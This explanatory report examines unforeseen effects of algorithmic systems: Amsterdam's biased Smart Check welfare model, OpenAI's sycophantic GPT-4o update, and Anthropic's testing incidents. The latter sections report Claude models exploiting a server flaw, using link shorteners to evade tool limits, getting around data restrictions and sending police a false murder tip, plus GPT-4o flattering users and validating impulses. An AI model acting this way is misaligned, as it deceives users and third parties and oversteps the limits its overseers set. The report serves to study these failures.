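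The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. One internal document forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since people who receive too much must repay the excess. The city therefore considered benefits to applicants from the start, but they all depended on the model being more accurate than the caseworkers.

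### How the model scored people

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Roughly, it learns how much each piece of information should raise or lower the risk score, then adds these amounts together. An official could see, for example, that an applicant's four addresses had raised the score and an earlier benefit claim had lowered it. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

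The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, previous benefits and number of addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Stand-ins are hard to avoid because even the number of addresses may indicate migration, as in the earlier example of the fictional Dutch town.

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, was one of the outsiders the city consulted. He warned that the model could learn biases from old investigations, for example if caseworkers had often been wrong about one ethnic group. The city admitted that deciding which past cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about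 7% of people. An explainable model lets officials see what it has learned from such data, but they still have to work out whether it is true.

### Advice on the design and advice to stop

Amsterdam completed a privacy assessment, an AI assessment, a security check and the Dutch rights assessment, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. Staff would also get training on automation bias. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

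In the autumn of 2021, officials presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they wanted to know whether it would help or hurt them. They were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council told the city to stop the project.

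The city published its own account of this in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The council objected to variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory. It also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, and it thought the whole exercise was disproportionate. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so for every 1,000 people whose data the model processed, about 970 would be honest. (The city could reply that it was also looking for innocent mistakes, which can put people in debt just as fraud can.)

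In response, the team cut the number of variables, removed age and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, as Openresearch.amsterdam reports. The team then continued the project. The council had no power to stop it and withdrew from the discussions. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

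Officials and council members seem to have been discussing different questions, since the officials wanted advice on how to build Smart Check and the council was telling them not to build it. In its later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, Openresearch.amsterdam advises teams to be clear from the start about which question they are asking, because taking part in design can be very different from taking part in a decision. Even the elected city council had little say. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked.

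### The first bias test

Before testing the model, the city had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model would wrongly flag, because needless investigations harm people and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across the groups.

In May 2022 the team ran the model on applications from the previous year. Human experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

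| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

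The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This finding was new, and the city might never have checked if it had not been building an algorithm.

### Why the measures conflict

Even a better model could fail on some measures. The table implies that about 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, against about 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had adjusted the model to flag 346 people per 1,000 in both groups, 137 of them wrongly. Three of the four rows would be equal. But only 403 of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, against 530 of the Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would have a 34% chance of being flagged (137 out of 403), compared with 26% for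 a Dutch applicant. The model would also miss more of the non-Dutch applicants who did need investigating, 388 against 261.

If the groups really differ, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure of bias, but a more accurate one could narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another in that situation. It is also uncertain how much the groups differed, because the 470 and the 597 depend on what investigators considered suspicious.

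The law does not settle which measure to use either. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Amsterdam had to make a value judgment, and it at least gave a reason for it.

### Changing the weights

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data, counting some past cases as more than one case and others as less than one.

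In an invented example, investigators found problems in 40 of 100 Western files and 60 of 100 non-Western files. The team counts each Western file with a problem as 1.25 files and each one without as 0.83. For non-Western files, it does the reverse. Each group then counts as 50 files with problems and 50 without, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

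On the test data, the correction almost eliminated the gaps in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The team did not try to correct the bias against men. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register, the city announced that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and could judge applications better than staff. The city listed both claims as advantages of the pilot, although the pilot was meant to find out whether the new method was better.

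Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made other disparities worse. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew too. The next table shows how this can happen, using invented figures for 400 applicants, 100 in each of the first four rows.

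| People wrongly flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, no children | 8 | 10 |
| Dutch, with children | 12 | 20 |
| Non-Dutch, no children | 18 | 8 |
| Non-Dutch, with children | 22 | 22 |
| **All Dutch** | 20 | 30 |
| **All non-Dutch** | 40 | 30 |
| **All without children** | 26 | 18 |
| **All with children** | 34 | 42 |

The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants has closed, so a team that checked only nationality would report success. But the gap between parents and everyone else has grown from 8 people to 24, and non-Dutch parents are no better off than before because all of the improvement went to non-Dutch people without children.

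Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, made a similar point in a letter to officials. He argued that even if the model became fair to migrants overall, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and the unfairness would be hard to notice. Testing every combination is unrealistic. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so 1,600 applicants divided evenly would leave 50 in each.

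### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports says live scoring began in June. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that needed attention. It was also now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups, but in the first test the model had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city says it had not examined.

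The model flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports has no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

The city gives a rosier account. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's version is better documented, because it has published its data and the city's account contains no figures. But any comparison with caseworkers is shaky. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. (The Pulitzer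 Center article, confusingly, has a human reviewing each application alongside the model.)

The two accounts may be compatible on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (both figures are guesses), a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The city could reasonably have called that inconclusive and still decided not to keep investigating people while it collected more data.

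### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unwanted discrimination. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024.

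In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter of October 10, the city's executive had told the local audit office that a ban on algorithms was undesirable and that a well-designed algorithm could even reduce human bias. The decision therefore did not reflect a general turn against algorithms. The auditors had examined three other algorithms and wanted the executive to make decisions about fairness itself and to discuss with the city council how certain it needed to be that an algorithm was free of bias. A few weeks later, the alderman applied a standard so demanding that caseworkers would not have met it either.

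Asked in 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, Bodaar answered "Niente, zero, nada". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but staff from existing teams did much of the work, so the total is uncertain. If the forecast savings of €2.4 million a year had been right, the project would have paid for itself in less than three months, which helps explain why officials wanted to try it. IJmker wondered whether the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person instead.

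### Did risk management work?

People who admire the project can point out that the city tested the model on old applications before it could hurt anyone, compared it with the existing process, ran a limited trial and stopped when the results were bad. Smart Check's live trial lasted a few months, while the childcare scandal went on for six years. Officials also gave journalists the material to criticise the project.

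In the trial, a model that had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants became biased against women and Dutch ones. The Participation Council and de Zwart had both warned of discrimination, but neither seems to have predicted this reversal. Its discovery in a trial fits NIST's preference for feedback over further analysis as a way to find unexpected effects. The case is also fairly good evidence for the third of the four steps, because the alderman's stated reason for stopping came directly from what the city had measured. The political risk of another scandal clearly mattered too, and it is impossible to say whether he would have stopped without it.

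However, the people most affected had told the city to stop 20 months earlier, before the first bias test. They objected partly because of bias, but they also asked whether checking everyone's data was proportionate when so few people committed fraud, which no bias test could answer. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued without answering that question. De Zwart said the city had used every responsible AI tool and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International (2023) makes the broader claim that experience shows it is almost impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.

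Dropping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the move "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on the bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the finding, and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

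So there is little evidence that people ended up better off. Some applicants in the pilot went through investigations that caseworkers might not have opened. Future applicants avoided the faulty model but still went through the existing process, which was also faulty. The project's most useful finding was a problem in that process, which the city did not then fix.

On balance, the critics are right about the order of events. The city could have put the council's objection to elected politicians in the spring of 2022, after it received the council's letter and before the pilot began. NIST's framework has a go/no-go decision at about that point. Politicians might legitimately have approved the project anyway, but they would have had to give reasons. Instead, they held their detailed discussion in March 2024, four months after the project ended.

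De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, which would have used the same skills. Such a system would also raise privacy problems, and a wrong flag might still worry someone or waste their time, but it would probably hurt them much less than an investigation. The official list of Smart Check's advantages covered fairness, efficiency and proportionality in checking applicants, which would not lead anyone to think of people who never applied.

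A public body that tried again would face clearer legal conditions. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes five conditions that the Dutch data protection authority set out in October 2024 for risk profiling without a specific law. The public body must address the risk of discrimination beforehand, keep checking for it, and have a person meaningfully review each case before there are consequences. The profiling must also have no other significant automatic effects, and the people concerned must be able to know about it. Çapkurt, a law lecturer at Leiden, considers this advice questionable, partly because European human rights law demands more.

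### How benefit recipients judge AI

Fifteen committee members are not a representative sample of Amsterdam's 35,000 welfare recipients, and De Koning's remark about emotion raises the possibility that the Participation Council was more hostile to Smart Check than ordinary recipients would have been. Surveys in other countries suggest, however, that the council's scepticism was not unusual.

*Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) summarises a survey of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain by researchers from the Toulouse School of Economics and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Participants imagined applying for benefits and chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human decision and getting a faster one from AI with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many accepted a small loss of accuracy in return for speed,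 but benefit recipients were significantly less willing.

The researchers also asked each group to guess what the other would choose. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even in the British survey, where some participants could earn a bonus for accurate guesses. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports no consistent error in recipients' guesses about the other group.

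This is a problem for the idea that prompts make designers think better about context. A cash bonus is about as direct a prompt to think harder about someone else's view as an experimenter can give, and it did not correct the mistake. A well-meaning official who has never claimed benefits could fill in every assessment carefully and still wrongly believe that applicants would accept the system, so asking applicants would be more reliable. The study is also evidence against relying on a survey of all residents, since the majority's view would hide the recipients'.

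Telling people that they could appeal an AI decision to a human administrator raised their trust only slightly, and many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI was just as fast and accurate. A right of appeal, which designers often suggest as a remedy, probably would not have persuaded the Participation Council, though there are good reasons to offer one.

The survey results apply only partly to Amsterdam. The choices were hypothetical, the participants were not Dutch, and the AI in the surveys made decisions about benefits, whereas Smart Check only recommended whom to investigate. Smart Check also did not offer applicants a faster answer in exchange for more mistakes. Recipients might have been more open to a system if the city could have shown them that it reduced pointless investigations.

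The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the alderman announced his decision to stop Smart Check. The formal decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city created a new advisory council under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city must explicitly consider this council's advice if it arrives on time, but does not have to follow it. Former members of the old council cannot join.

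## Effects that OpenAI and Anthropic did not foresee

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because a trial on real applicants went badly. In April 2025, OpenAI also tested an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everybody on April 24 and 25. The update made GPT-4o, the language model that ran ChatGPT at the time, excessively agreeable, or "sycophantic". The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

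OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin". He preferred the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, which reminded him of a good report on a computer outage. Most of the public detail about the release comes from this second post.

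### How user ratings entered training

Late in a model's training, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores the answers it writes, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

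The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of a user. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a plan to spend all their savings on opening a café. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. One change gives users' ratings 30% of the weight. Another lets the model mention what it remembers about the user, which makes the flattering answer seem better informed and raises its main score from 5 to 7.

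| Version | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| User ratings only | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Memory only | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Both changes | 6.8 | 7.6 |

A team that tested each change separately would see the candid answer win every time. The real causes may have been more complicated. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

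### What the tests showed and what the testers sensed

Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but focused on direct harm by malicious users. That focus left out well-meaning users whom the model encourages in a bad decision.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company's published rules for its models also discouraged the behavior, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

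The trial with users was an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. This is a poor way to detect flattery, because the people rating the answers are the ones the model is flattering. It also detects rare harm poorly. Suppose the update seriously harmed one user in 1,000. A trial with 10,000 people would include about ten of them, who would barely affect the average even if they all complained, and some might well click thumbs-up. At the same rate, the update would seriously harm 500,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

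Some expert testers, OpenAI employees who spend time talking to each new model, warned that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good measurements over this vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In this case, the evidence of a benefit outweighed the only sign of harm, but it showed only that people enjoyed the answers, which doesn't mean the answers helped them. NIST's claim covers positive impacts, and this example is a reason to examine them as sceptically as negative ones.

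OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. If they had doubts about four updates out of ten and only one of those four was harmful, blocking all four would delay three good ones. But OpenAI could also have postponed the launch for a week, asked the testers what exactly felt wrong, and written a quick test for it. Delaying three good updates by a week each would have done little harm.

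### From homework to personal advice

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ...". This use had not been a primary focus of OpenAI's safety work.

An agreeable answer about the wording of a school essay does little damage. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Agreeableness became more dangerous because people used the product for a different purpose, as with the forum classifier in the job-screening example.

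People could start using OpenAI's product for emotional support without OpenAI deciding to offer it. An assessment that a company repeats only when it changes its product can miss such a shift. The regular reviews that Canada and Microsoft require could have caught this one, which took a year, if reviewers had checked what people were typing instead of copying the previous description.

OpenAI also expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it, so users who noticed ChatGPT becoming more enthusiastic about their plans could easily have concluded that the plans had improved.

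### Whether the new release rules worked

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try models earlier, give more weight to staff testers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

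These promises address the decision that went wrong, and they are unusually specific. OpenAI wrote these rules and applies them to itself. In August 2025, the company reported some progress in the system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest version of GPT-4o.

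That is decent evidence that OpenAI had started to measure sycophancy and could reduce it, but much weaker evidence for the rule about blocking launches. The best test of that rule would be an update that scored well on every metric but that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked it. Companies have little reason to announce the launches they cancel, so the rule could be working well without any outsider knowing.

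When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored an earlier version of ChatGPT that was also harmful. According to the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before April, although the update made this much worse.

### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on websites whose owners didn't know about the tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

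In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented sighting through their tip form. The submission went through a spam filter, and no detective received the tip.

Anthropic had considered some possible harms before the test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade it to log in anywhere, open an account, give out personal data, buy anything or make a destructive submission, but did not forbid submitting forms. None of these rules addressed the possibility that a stranger would read and believe what Claude wrote.

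Designers could have found this gap by asking who receives the forms on a random web page, even if they didn't foresee a false murder tip. The recipients include police officers, doctors' receptionists and people who run small charities, all indirect stakeholders in a test they had never heard of.

Anthropic regarded the exercise as a test, but for the Philadelphia police it was a deployment, because Claude was working in their setting, under their rules and on a case with a real victim. Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody could describe the context beforehand. NIST suggests considering not going ahead when risks are that hard to map, and Anthropic could have run Claude on saved copies of web pages instead.

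Other tests had also unexpectedly affected people and systems outside them. A supposedly closed test environment stayed connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave its cyber tests internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped giving these tests internet access.

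### Eighty-one days until the police knew

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7 (October 8, according to Anthropic's report). The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department also said unsolved cases involve grieving families.

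The delay was partly due to the order in which Anthropic reviewed its tests. It began to review old test records in July, after OpenAI had disclosed incidents. It started with cybersecurity tests and left supposedly lower-risk ones, including the random-page test, until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). This order makes sense if breaking into a system is worse than submitting a web form. But it relied on the original judgement of which tests were risky, which delayed the discovery that this judgement was wrong.

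The volume of records made incidents hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated September 9, describes a first search of roughly 141,000 records that missed some tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these, just under 2%, for Claude to examine. Anthropic announced that it had found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. The police tip turned up 19 days later. The wider search may not have covered the random-page test, or it may have missed a form because it was designed to find break-ins.

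Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip. It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the reported cases when staff tested them, and it is changing how it trains Claude.

The suspension is a clear example of a changed decision and, unlike the federal withdrawals in April 2026, is directly linked to a finding. But companies test models on the live internet because customers use them there, and a model may behave differently on saved pages. If the suspension is long, customers could discover the next problem before testers do, so the stated condition for restoring access matters.

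It is harder to judge whether the change left anyone better off, because the tip did little damage. Novaknown attributes the limited damage to the spam filter rather than to anything Anthropic built. A more convincing tip, with a name and a phone number, might have sent an investigator to the wrong street.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, it has become part of everyday life, and changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples was a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

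The dilemma limits what NIST's prompts can achieve. A team that completes a form before launch does so while changes are still easy to make, as Selbst recommends, but also when it knows least about its users.

ChatGPT seems to escape the second half of the dilemma, but only because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after completing the release, and returning everyone to the earlier version took about 24 hours, faster than any government could remove a motorway. If OpenAI had published the model for people to download, it could not have taken back the copies.

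People's habits were also harder to change than the software. In April 2025, OpenAI removed an unpopular update to GPT-4o overnight. When it replaced GPT-4o itself with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it gave paying customers the old model back within days. Some users had come to rely on the old model's warmth.

Anthropic could easily turn off internet access, but it could not take back a form that had already been sent. A test that can affect strangers therefore needs more thought beforehand than a test whose results the company can delete.

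### What people could have foreseen

Collingridge was writing about effects that people cannot know in time. Neither company's case fits this description very well.

OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy, had written a rule against it, and sensed that something was wrong. But nobody turned the concern into a test or gave the testers' unease enough weight to delay a launch. Another questionnaire would have helped only if it had changed who could block the launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council was in much the same position when it told the city to stop.

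OpenAI could hardly have known in advance how strongly the separate changes would combine. It could have found out only by testing the finished model for sycophancy, and it had no such test.

No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic noticed the danger of the random-page test before July 18. Anthropic could have foreseen the general kind of danger, though not the details, and a tool like Farsight might well have suggested it. Anthropic had less of an excuse after July 30, because it had just told the public that its models had reached real systems during tests, yet the random-page test ran for another two months. Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Novaknown relays a report that 19 of them date from August.

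It is easy to judge OpenAI and Anthropic unfairly, because almost any effect looks foreseeable after an accident. A list of every conceivable effect would be too long to use. Chatbots may also have effects that no one has noticed yet. A study of known incidents can't include these, so the cases that become public make foresight look more useful than it is.

### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

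Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct, and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong. In software, this means releasing a product to a few people first, watching what happens, and telling others about failures. NIST follows the same logic when it relies on feedback to identify unanticipated impacts.

Releasing in stages limits the damage. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 suffers serious harm, a release to 1% of weekly users harms about 5,000 people instead of 500,000. But OpenAI tried its update on a few users first, and the result encouraged it to go ahead. A small release helps only if the company measures the right thing, which takes some foresight. Amsterdam's trial was more useful because the city had decided beforehand to look for wrongful flags.

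Monitoring worked quickly at OpenAI and slowly at Anthropic. Millions of people could see ChatGPT's answers and complain about them, so the problem was obvious by the Sunday after the release. The police did not know they had received anything from Claude. Monitoring that waits for complaints will miss people who do not know they have received something from an AI. This is also the weak point of the EU's monitoring duties.

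Reports of incidents can prompt other organisations to look for the same problem, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. Outside scrutiny also helped. While Anthropic was preparing to share records with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that its first search had missed some, and those contained a fourth break-in. This is some of the better evidence for NIST's idea, because people noticed something new while getting ready to answer an outsider's questions.

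Most reporting still depends on companies' goodwill. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public collection by an evaluator, draws 24 of its incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's own publications and three from OpenAI's. Companies shared two more anonymously. Anthropic's count may be highest only because it published the most, not because its models are the worst. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underscored the need for independent verification. US officials have since said that AI companies must notify affected parties (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

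The main objection to relying on feedback is that somebody has to be harmed first. The first 1% of users bear a risk for everybody else, usually without agreeing to it. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's tone, which a company can fix in a day, but it would be a bad way to learn that a model misallocates donor kidneys. Closer monitoring also means reading more private conversations. A team therefore needs to forecast well enough to know which mistakes it can't undo, and it can leave more of the others to monitoring.

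### An unexpected benefit

Feedback can also reveal good effects that no one planned. The AI company DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, on single protein chains. In July 2021, within days of the code's release, Yoshitaka Moriwaki, a bioinformatician at the University of Tokyo, showed that it could often predict how two proteins fit together as well. He joined the two with an artificial linker, so that the program processed them as one long protein. Many biologists care more about how proteins fit together than about their individual shapes, because proteins do much of their work in combination. That October, DeepMind described a version trained to predict how proteins fit together.

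The released program turned out to be useful for something it had not been trained to do, and an outsider announced this on Twitter. DeepMind's researchers might have discovered it without him.

A standard review probably would not have recorded this. In Microsoft's assessment, a team lists benefits for each intended use, and joining two proteins would have counted as an unsupported use, close to misuse. Canada's form has space for expected benefits, but not for one that a stranger discovers the following week. Incident databases collect failures. NIST's framework comes closest because Map 5 covers beneficial effects and includes feedback about unanticipated ones, but someone would still have had to send the tweet to the team that kept the records.

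Finding more of these benefits would not be difficult. A company could ask users what they were surprised to be able to do with its product, and pass the answers to the people who review the product's risks. OpenAI had an especially good opportunity when it noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. It sensibly made this use part of its safety work, but some of those people were presumably getting help they could not find or afford elsewhere. OpenAI can't identify them from thumbs-up ratings, because a user may give the same rating to good advice and to flattery.
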